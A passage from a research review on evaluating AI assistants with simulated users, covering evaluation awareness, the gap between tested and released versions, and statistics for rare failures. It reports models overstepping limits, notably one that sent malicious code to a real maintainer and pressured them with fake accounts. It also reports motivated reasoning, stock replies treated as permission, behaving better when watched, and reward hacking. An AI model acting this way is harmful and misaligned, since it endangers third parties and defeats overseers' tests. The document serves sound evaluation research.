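The study also shows how easily a simulated patient can alter the case. A language model was told to rewrite 60 case descriptions in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A doctor found that eight rewrites had changed the content or how urgent the case seemed, for example by softening a warning sign, and the researchers replaced those eight.

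### Simulated people in distress

Testing an unproven chatbot on suicidal people could harm them. This makes simulated users more valuable here than almost anywhere else, but it also makes it harder to check whether they find the harms that real users would meet.

*VERA-MH* (2026) uses simulated users to test how safely chatbots handle conversations about mental health. In earlier work on the benchmark, clinicians rated the conversations for realism, but the paper warns against reading much into those ratings because it isn't clear what the clinicians should have compared the conversations with. They probably know therapy sessions best, and people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. The paper also warns that a model told to play someone from a particular group may produce a stereotype, and proposes a separate study of the conversations' realism.

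*PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated patients with depression to a human reference, and reports that its scores agree strongly with the judgments of mental health professionals. Its main purpose is to find good simulated patients for training new counsellors. A simulated patient that is realistic in a counselling session may still be a poor model of someone typing to a chatbot alone.

Professional judgment may not be enough on its own. The people who read Meshi and colleagues' shopping transcripts judged the customers' frustration poorly. Clinicians are trained to recognise distress, but they usually have a face and a voice to judge from as well as words.

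If simulated people in distress resemble simulated customers, they will say too much too soon. A model told to play someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them might say so in its first message, and most assistants would recognise a possible delusion. It would be harder to recognise if the person asked about hidden cameras, then about radio signals, and mentioned the neighbours only after an hour. A better check than a realism rating would be to compare how and when the crucial information comes out in simulated conversations and in real ones that people have agreed to share.

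### Varying how much the user obeys and explains

An evaluator who finds a harmful conversation can rerun it with simulated users who respond differently. Suppose an assistant suggests that a simulated patient stop taking a medicine, and the patient asks how. The evaluator could rerun the scenario with a patient who objects, one who says they will ask their doctor first, and one who ignores the suggestion. If harm follows only when the patient agrees to everything, the assistant still has a fault, but the number of real patients it would hurt depends on how many would agree.

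The same approach works for what the user reveals. One patient could list every symptom at once, another could mention only the most annoying one, and a third could give the important facts only when asked. If an assistant is safe with the first patient but dangerous with the second, most tests with articulate users would miss the problem.

These variations show which traits matter, but not how common those traits are. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could take real behaviour directly from YouTube viewing histories, but evaluators can't replay a patient's old messages to a new assistant in the same way.

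### Harms that leave no trace in the log

A company can't tell whether simulated users find the harms that real users meet just by checking its interaction logs, because many harms happen after the conversation ends. If a chatbot tells someone with a serious infection to wait two days, the log contains a polite exchange and perhaps a thank-you. The log might show nothing more, whether the person then recovers, goes to hospital or dies.

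Sometimes the harm falls on somebody who never used the system. When a shop's assistant gives a customer a stranger's address, the log shows only that the customer got what they asked for. In a real version of the building-permit case that Jia and colleagues simulated, the user would have been pleased, and the people at risk would have been those who later worked in the building.

Changes in belief are just as hard to observe. Haroon and colleagues could record which videos YouTube recommended, but not how those videos would affect a viewer's opinions. Chen and colleagues needed surveys as well as browsing records to learn about the attitudes of people who watched extremist channels.

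Incident reports provide some evidence of the harms that real users meet. Reiter describes public databases of harm from chatbots and a few case reports in medical journals; the case reports are probably more accurate. But governments don't require anyone to report these incidents, and most people have never heard of the databases, so coverage is very uneven. If simulated users find a harm that no database contains, it may never happen to real users, or it may happen without anyone connecting it to a chatbot.

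Following up with real users would be more informative. A health service could contact users of its chatbot a week later, with their consent, and compare the advice they received with what a doctor eventually found. This would be slow and expensive, and the people worst affected might be the least likely to answer.

A simulated patient can't be followed up, so a grader has to judge from the transcript whether the advice would have hurt anyone. Even doctors can disagree about that. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to re-examine 15 answers that had been hard to grade. In just six cases, the doctor's own view of the right level of care fell within the range that the original test accepted.

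## What changes when the assistant can recognise the test?

Researchers evaluating search engines could usually assume that an engine returns the same results for "wildlife extinction" whether a person or a program typed it. Some live platforms do treat bots differently, as TikTok did, but an engine running on a test collection receives only the words of the query. An odd query may produce odd results, but the engine won't return better results because it is being tested.

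A language model responds only to the text it receives, but that text may contain clues about who wrote it and why. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its tendency to say so. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the simulated user, "This isn't how people actually change their minds", and then, "I think you're testing me". Fortune (2025) reported that such remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange.

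Its effect on a measured failure rate depends on three numbers:

measured rate = d × f_test + (1 − d) × f_real

When an assistant recognises some tests, its measured failure rate is a weighted average of its failure rate in those tests and its failure rate in conversations it takes for real. Suppose assistant A never recognises a test and fails 4% of the time. Assistant B recognises 80% of tests and fails in 1% of those, but it fails in 6% of conversations it takes for real. B's measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%, half of A's, but B fails 6% of the time with real users, compared with 4% for A.

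A simulated user could have ranked every earlier assistant correctly, for a Kendall's tau of 1, and still rank this pair wrongly. If the earlier assistants couldn't recognise a test, checking the simulated user against them would not have revealed the problem.

Recognition does not distort the result if the model's rate of harmful behaviour is the same in conversations it treats as tests (f_test) and those it treats as real (f_real). If f_test is higher, because the model treats its actions in a test as having no consequences, the test exaggerates the danger. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the model's behaviour changes as well as how often it recognises the test. Most published evidence is about recognition rather than the change in behaviour.

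### Telling a test from real use

In an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models of the time whether transcripts came from tests or real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the set contained 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which the assistant used tools.

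Li and colleagues updated the experiment with 746 transcripts and 12 models. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. The best of the 12 was Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer Claude models have since overtaken. Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task such as processing a refund.

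Models probably recognise tests more often than they say so unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. The classifier could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 for every model. It could have picked up some other difference between the two sets of prompts, so this doesn't quite prove that the models represent "this is a test". Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

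Developers have reported for more than a year that models can recognise tests. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld full results from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do outside a test. In the 2026 card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic adds in the card for Mythos 5 that awareness of being tested is "not always verbalized".

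For the newest models, Anthropic has tried to measure awareness of being tested that affects a decision. An investigator model reviews each audit transcript using tools that read the tested model's internal states, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appears to have shaped a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much, which a reader would need to know to correct the audit's scores.

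### Does recognition change behaviour?

Researchers can study this by telling a model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%, so it apparently made little use of the information.

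The post calls these results very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The true gap could also be larger than 27 points, because Fable 5.2 may have recognised the test even in some runs without the extra line. Even so, an evaluator comparing the two versions would want to know that the newer one responds to such a line and the older one hardly does.

In the best-studied case, a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access enabled. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted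 malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", an invented part of the exercise. To find out whether this explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. They restarted the model just before it submitted the code and gave it a summary of its work so far, with up to 16 added statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or stopped and questioned it.

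With about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task with all 16 insertions in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have, and that the dates were in 2026, although the model itself came out in June 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that let the model finish its task, so they suspect "motivated reasoning".

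The replay was itself a simulation, so a model that recognised this would have had an excuse to continue. That seems unlikely to explain most of the result, since in fewer than 10% of runs in a related test did Mythos 5 state that its tool results were fake. More generally, a model's answer to a direct question can be a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a task. An evaluator who asks an assistant "Is this a test?" after a conversation learns what it can work out when asked, but that may not have affected how it treated the customer.

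### Better behaviour or better detection?

In a related test, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Among later Claude models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

This improvement is less impressive because the models weren't equally likely to recognise the test. Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports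 that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. AISI uses the term "simulation awareness" for a model's belief that its surroundings are fake, whether or not it suspects that anyone is judging its conduct. This belief may make a model behave worse than usual because it thinks its victims are imaginary, whereas suspecting a test of its conduct may make it behave better.

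In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) think simulation awareness may have caused some of Astra's attacks, but they still find its behaviour concerning. The model often attacked while unsure whether its targets were real, and some of its evidence that they were fake was wrong. For example, it dismissed one 64-character code as fake, claiming it had only 63 characters.

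The simulated user in this test gave the same reply to every question Astra asked: "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most bad behaviour in early testing, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It treated the stock reply as permission in 44%, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was automatic. A real supervisor would often have said no. The test therefore shows how Astra behaves when nobody is supervising it. That situation is realistic for software that runs overnight, but the results are a poor guide to how Astra behaves with someone at the keyboard.

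Evaluators can't discard every run in which the model says its surroundings are simulated, because models sometimes say this in real use too. Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its models. Järviniemi's group recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test deserves less weight, because its developers need to know how it behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

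### Making a test harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make the test more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes to Petri, in which an auditor model plays the user. One is the filter that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages. The other is a set of rewritten scenarios with more concrete names and places, fewer hints that nobody is watching, and temptations that come later and stand out less.

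Across the Claude models tested, the filter alone reduced the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new scenarios alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned a test in 40% of transcripts would mention one in about 21%. Anthropic measured awareness from what the models wrote in their reasoning. It expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

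Rates of bad behaviour mostly stayed about the same. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests this was because the temptation was now so well hidden that some models missed it. An evaluator who looked only at the scores might have mistaken this for restraint.

Filters can't remove every sign that a scenario is a test. Developers can fix a simulated user who writes strangely or a tool that gives inconsistent answers, but a scenario may also look like a test because of what it tests. A request for a stranger's address is the sort of thing an evaluator would ask, however naturally the shop's simulated customer writes.

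In another project, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts (an assistant's standing instructions), tool definitions and code instead of having it invent them. A judge model compared audit transcripts with transcripts from real use and chose which looked more real. The realism win rate, or how often the judge chose the audit transcript, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart. The measure is rather fragile, because the order in which the judge sees the transcripts can change its choice. The rate at which models gamed their tasks didn't change significantly. Either the models hadn't been adjusting their behaviour to the artificial details, or enough clues remained for them to keep doing so.

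AISI has built a coding-assistant test that is closer to real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used it to check whether four models would sabotage safety research at an AI company and found no confirmed case. The models could barely distinguish the test's transcripts from real ones, which makes the result more convincing than if they had easily recognised the test.

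### Using real conversations

In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes recent conversations between real users and an older model, removes the older model's reply and has a new model write another. Graders then search the new replies for bad behaviour. OpenAI says the method avoids most of the clues that give a test away, because real people wrote the users' messages for their own reasons.

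An earlier version of the method made tests less recognisable. GPT-5 judged that it was in an evaluation about 10% of the time in OpenAI's ordinary tests and substantially less often in tests built from real traffic. GPT-5.1 did so only 4% of the time in the ordinary tests, so the rate doesn't always rise with newer models.

Replaying recorded conversations can't replace simulated users, because it normally tests one reply and a recording can't answer the new model's questions. The earlier part of the conversation also contains the older model's words. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, but the company that made the original model still affected how realistic the conversations looked to other models. Every judge model, whichever company made it, found Claude's conversations the most realistic.

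Most outsiders can't use a company's private conversations. They could start from WildChat, the public collection that Naous and colleagues used to train UserLM, but OpenAI suspects that people who volunteered their chats left out sensitive ones, and AI use has changed since then. A shop with its own chat records is better placed because it could use real customers' opening messages, with the names changed, and have a model play the customer only after the assistant's replies differ from those in the recorded conversation.

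### When related models play every part

A test can mislead even if the assistant never recognises it, because the user, the assistant and the grader may all come from the same family of models. GPT-5.4 had three roles in Jia and colleagues' benchmark, and Opus 5 was the auditor, the classifier and one of the models tested in AISI's hacking tests. Related models may have learned the same mistakes. A simulated patient may never mention the symptom that the assistant would misread, and a related grader may rate the assistant's bad advice as reasonable.

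Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations. If the judge misses a fifth of these cases, the measured rate will be 4%. If the judge shares most of the assistant's misconceptions and misses three-fifths, the measured rate will be 2%. A rival's assistant that also gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations, but shares fewer of the judge's misconceptions, will appear more dangerous.

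There is little direct evidence of how large this bias is in safety tests. Li and colleagues found little favouritism when models rated how much transcripts of real use looked like tests. Models gave an average score of 0.498 to transcripts from their own family and 0.521 to those from other families. The study did not test whether models overlook errors made by models from their own family.

Search researchers have argued about a very similar problem. Human relevance judgments are the most expensive part of a test collection, and a language model can produce them for almost nothing. Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) that a model's labels were as accurate as human labellers'. After the 2024 TREC contest, Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues compared two rankings of 77 entries from 19 teams, one based on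 a model's judgments and the other on people's. The rankings correlated highly, and the researchers concluded that the model could replace human assessors for this purpose.

Ian Soboroff, who works at the US standards institute that runs TREC, disagrees in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). A search engine's task is essentially to judge whether documents are relevant. If a model's judgments define the right answer, an engine built on the same model can get a perfect score. An engine that judges relevance better than the model loses points wherever the two differ, so the evaluation can't detect progress beyond the model.

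In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz demonstrated another weakness of automatic judging. They described a contest entry that was designed to exploit it and got an artificially high score. They also doubted that a model's agreement with human judges on existing search engines shows how well it will judge future ones, particularly once developers start to optimise for its scores.

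The defenders have good evidence that model judges can rank a varied set of existing search engines, but the critics' argument seems more important for safety tests. Developers often use language models as graders in training, so an assistant may have learned what such graders approve of, much as Clarke and Dietz's entry was built to do. A high score from a related judge could then mean either that the assistant is safe or that it has learned to sound safe.

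In search evaluation, people who distrust a model's judgments can judge the same documents themselves. This remedy works less well for conversations. People can regrade a transcript, but that won't show what would have happened if the simulated customer had asked a different question. An evaluator therefore needs to vary the model that plays the user as well as the one that grades. Petri 2.0's published comparison varied both, with auditors from two companies and judges from three. Even that may not be enough if all the companies trained their models on much the same text.

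### The version tested and the version released

The assistant that people use may also differ from the one in the test. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or outdated, as were about a third of Claude's. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

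The nonprofit's reply answers the objection fairly well because it is based on the product that voters use. The two versions could still get different questions wrong even if their overall error rates are similar, so it would help to put every question to both.

In safety tests, the difference is often deliberate. Anthropic and AISI both switched off the safeguards against hacking in the tests described above to see what the models would do without them. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of Astra's behaviour. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra production safeguards, and reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result describes the model without the safeguards that would be on for customers.

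Even a model's name can be misleading. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A result for one may not hold for the other if the test involves cybersecurity or biology.

The released version can also be the more dangerous one. A shop adds its own instructions and tools, and access to its customers' records, none of which the model's developer has tested. To test all this, the shop could connect a copy of its complete assistant to a database of invented customers, leave every safeguard on, and have the simulated customers use the same chat window as real ones.

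## Can simulated tests estimate how often an assistant fails?

Suppose the shop runs this test with 3,000 simulated conversations, and its assistant never reveals a stranger's address. The shop expects 10 million real conversations in the coming year and wants to know how many will include a leak.

Search evaluators rarely had to estimate how often a system fails, because they mostly compared averages. If an engine scores 0.5 on 49 topics and 0 on the fiftieth, its average falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, and the person with the fiftieth topic can reword the query. An assistant that leaks an address in one of every 50,000 conversations also looks almost perfect on average, but it will leak 200 addresses a year if it handles the shop's 10 million conversations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model answers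 a million queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance will happen about once a day.

### What a clean test shows

If an assistant fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. The shop can ask how high p could be before a clean test became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

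By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 conversations without a leaked address put the 95% upper bound on the leak rate at about 0.1%, or one leak per thousand conversations. At that rate, the assistant would leak 10,000 addresses in 10 million conversations. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

Halving the bound takes twice as many conversations. To rule out more than 100 leaks a year, the shop would need 300,000 conversations without a leak. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a test of about 100,000 replies per model. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a test of that size.

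The bound also depends on how the shop ran the test. If the 3,000 conversations came from 30 scenarios run 100 times each, the shop has learned a lot about those scenarios but very little about any others. Because the shop sampled only 30 situations, the assistant could still leak addresses in as many as 10% of the situations it will meet. The bound also doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, if the grader detects only half of all leaks.

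Most importantly, the rule applies to real use only if the test conversations resemble a random sample of real ones. If all three thousand simulated customers were polite and asked about their own orders, the test would put a bound only on how often such customers cause a leak. The bound would also be too low if the assistant recognised the test and behaved better during it.

### Weighting by traffic

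Evaluators usually don't want a test that copies real traffic exactly, because most of it would be routine. They can test difficult conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum over groups of users:

R = Σ w_g f_g

Here w_g is group g's share of real traffic and f_g is the assistant's failure rate with that group. Suppose the shop tests for wrong refunds by simulating three kinds of conversation, 1,000 of each.

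| Kind of conversation | Share of the test | Share of real traffic | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 33.3% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Return | 33.3% | 18% | 0.4% |
| Disputed charge | 33.3% | 2% | 3% |

The plain average of the three rates is about 1.2%, but weighting them by real traffic gives 0.21%. In 10 million conversations, those rates would mean about 117,000 and 21,000 wrong refunds, respectively. Testing disputed charges heavily was still worthwhile, because a test of 3,000 conversations in the same proportions as real traffic would include only 60 disputes, with perhaps one or two failures to learn from.

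Reweighting can't help with a group that the simulation leaves out. Suppose 1% of customers write in a dialect that no simulated customer uses, and the assistant fails them 2% of the time. They add 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% to the overall failure rate, or 2,000 failures in 10 million conversations. The shop knows the group's share, w_g, from its logs but has no failure rate, f_g, to multiply it by. If it scales up the other groups' weights to fill the missing 1%, it assumes that the assistant fails dialect speakers as often as it fails other customers. Without that assumption, the group could add anywhere from zero to 100,000 failures.

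*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), a guide to combining predictions with real measurements, describes a similar requirement, called positivity, that every part of the population must have a real chance of being measured. Meeting this requirement may not be enough in a small test. If the shop's 3,000 conversations were a perfect sample of its traffic, about 30 would come from dialect speakers, and there would be a 55% chance that the assistant failed in none of those 30.

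The traffic shares also may not fit a new assistant, because they come from conversations with an older one. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives the example of customers booking a flight who may be frustrated because the old assistant gave them unhelpful answers. A better assistant would have fewer frustrated customers. Attackers are even harder to weight because they don't arrive at random. Once one attacker finds a weakness, others may use it thousands of times in a day.

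### Correcting the simulation with people

Weighting corrects the mix of users but leaves each simulated user as unrealistic as before. To correct for that, the shop can have people play some of the same scenarios and measure how far the simulation was off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this kind of correction. AI evaluators have mostly used it to combine cheap verdicts from a judge model with a few human verdicts, but it works for simulated users too:

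estimate = simulated failure rate on many scenarios + average (human result − simulated result) on paired scenarios

Suppose the assistant fails in 2% of 5,000 simulated scenarios. The shop then picks another 200 scenarios at random and runs each one twice, once with a person and once with a simulated user. The assistant fails with 10 of the people and 4 of the simulated users. Its failure rate is therefore (10 − 4)/200 = 3 percentage points higher with people, so the corrected estimate is 2% + 3% = 5%.

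The shop could have got the same 5% estimate from the 200 people alone (10/200). The simulation is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise, which depends on whether the assistant fails in the same scenarios with people as with simulated users. With 200 people and no simulation, the 95% margin of error is ±3.0 percentage points.

| Simulated failures that coincide with a human failure | Margin with the plain correction | Margin with the tuned correction |
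|---|---|---|
| None of the 4 | 3.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 of the 4 | 3.1 points | 2.9 points |
| All 4 | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |

If only two of the failures appear in both the human and simulated results, the plain correction is slightly worse than ignoring the simulation. Song and colleagues explain that when the human sample is a small part of the total, the correction helps only when the variance of the simulated results is less than twice their covariance with the human results. Here the variance is 0.0196, and twice the covariance is 0.018 with two shared failures and 0.038 with four.

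The last column uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies the simulated results by a number between 0 and 1. The number is closer to 1 when the simulated results better predict the human results. At 0, the estimate uses only the human sample. In one of the paper's examples, about deforestation, the method without this multiplier did worse than the direct observations alone when there were many observations, while the method with it did better than both.

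Even the best result in the table is a modest gain. The shop could reach a margin of 2.4 points without any simulation by testing about 320 people instead of 200, so the simulated conversations replace about 120 human ones. That may be worthwhile when participants are expensive, but it is much less than one would expect from the number 5,000. Running each simulated scenario many times and using its failure rate instead of a single result should make the correction more precise, because it removes some of the randomness from the simulated results.

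The method doesn't require the simulated users to be realistic, but the 200 scenarios have to come from the same population as the 5,000. The shop also mustn't use those 200 human conversations to improve the simulated users beforehand, because the simulation would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. When Song and colleagues deliberately made this mistake with data on house prices, the margins of error were too small. Dou and colleagues wrote profiles from the same conversations they wanted to reproduce, and using those profiles here would cause the same problem.

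Most versions of the method assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on the results, so an evaluator who chooses each new human test after seeing the last result needs a different formula. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) provides one for ranking models. If angry or distressed customers refuse to join the study, both the human sample and the corrected estimate will be biased, whichever formula the evaluator uses.

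The correction also works poorly for rare failures. If the assistant leaks an address in one of every thousand conversations with people, there is an 82% chance that 200 people will see no leak. The shop would then have no human failures to use in correcting the simulation. If one of the 200 paired simulated users caused a leak and the overall simulated rate was 0.1%, the estimate would be 0.1% − 0.5% = −0.4%, which is impossible. The rule of three gives a more realistic answer, that the rate with people is probably below 1.5%.

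### Forecasting failures that the test never produced

Some researchers have tried to predict rare failures from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the fact that a model may give a different answer each time it receives the same query. A query that produced a refusal once might produce dangerous instructions in one of every 10,000 attempts. They call this chance p the query's elicitation probability and estimate it for every query in the test. They then convert it to a score:

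ψ = −log(−log p)

For each of the ten riskiest queries, researchers plot the score against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. The points often lie close to a straight line, and extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest query has a probability of one in 10,000. On a straight line, −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here, using base-10 logs, it shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so the next two values are about 2.67 and 1.78. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

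Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be in much larger samples. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time across all sample sizes, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

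A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance that the assistant would produce one particular sentence, which is quick to compute, rather than any harmful answer. A smaller check with a broader definition of success also gave good forecasts. But none of the tests went beyond a thousandfold increase in queries, and all of them drew the large sample from the same source as the small one.

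That last condition fails in real use if a rare kind of user is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on WildChat messages with a toxicity label. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. The line describes only the kinds of message in the test, so a rare and more provocative kind can lie far above it.

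To address this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse, so they added a precaution against this. Without the precaution, and with a fixed split of the training messages, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. With the precaution, the highest chance of a leak fell steeply. On the toxic messages, a gentler form of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2.

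### Making rare failures more common

A different approach is to make the failure happen more often and then correct for having done so. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a failure with probability μ turns up about once in every 1/μ ordinary runs, so measuring a one-in-a-million failure directly takes millions of runs. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal signals to create a less safe version of it. They sample answers from this version and give each harmful answer a weight:

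weight = chance of this answer from the real model / chance of this answer from the unsafe version

If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and those answers have an average weight of 0.001, the real model's rate of harmful answers is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.02%. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the real model repeatedly.

Their results also show that testing each request once can miss many requests that sometimes get harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Wording mattered just as much. A request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4,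 but one harmless-looking rewording raised the chance to 19%. A test in which the simulated user always phrases a request the same way could therefore misestimate the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's internal workings, which a shop renting an assistant from a developer wouldn't have. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, don't need an unsafe version of the model. They sample only from the original and keep shifting effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

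Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single requests. They propose to extend it to whole conversations by having a simulated user write the later messages. The weights would correct for the unsafe version of the assistant but not for an unrealistic user. If real customers lose their temper after three bad answers and simulated ones never do, the estimate could be wrong even if it is very precise.

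### Forecasts that someone checked

OpenAI has compared the failure rates it predicted before release with those it measured afterward. It made the predictions using Deployment Simulation, in which a new model writes the next reply in recorded conversations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predictions for its GPT-5 series were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

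The test covered 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI made its main predictions before looking at the results from real use. The least accurate was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product. OpenAI estimates that with an identical setup, its worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

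Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like its predecessor predicted its behaviour about as well overall as the simulation did. The simulation gave the better prediction for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and the assumption did for the other nine. The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the better prediction for eight of those 11. It also correctly predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a difficult test can be good at finding failures but nearly useless for predicting how their rates will change.

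These are the best checks so far of a safety forecast against real use, but they didn't involve simulated users. The same automatic graders produced both the predicted and observed rates, so the checks can't reveal harms that those graders always miss. The method also can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

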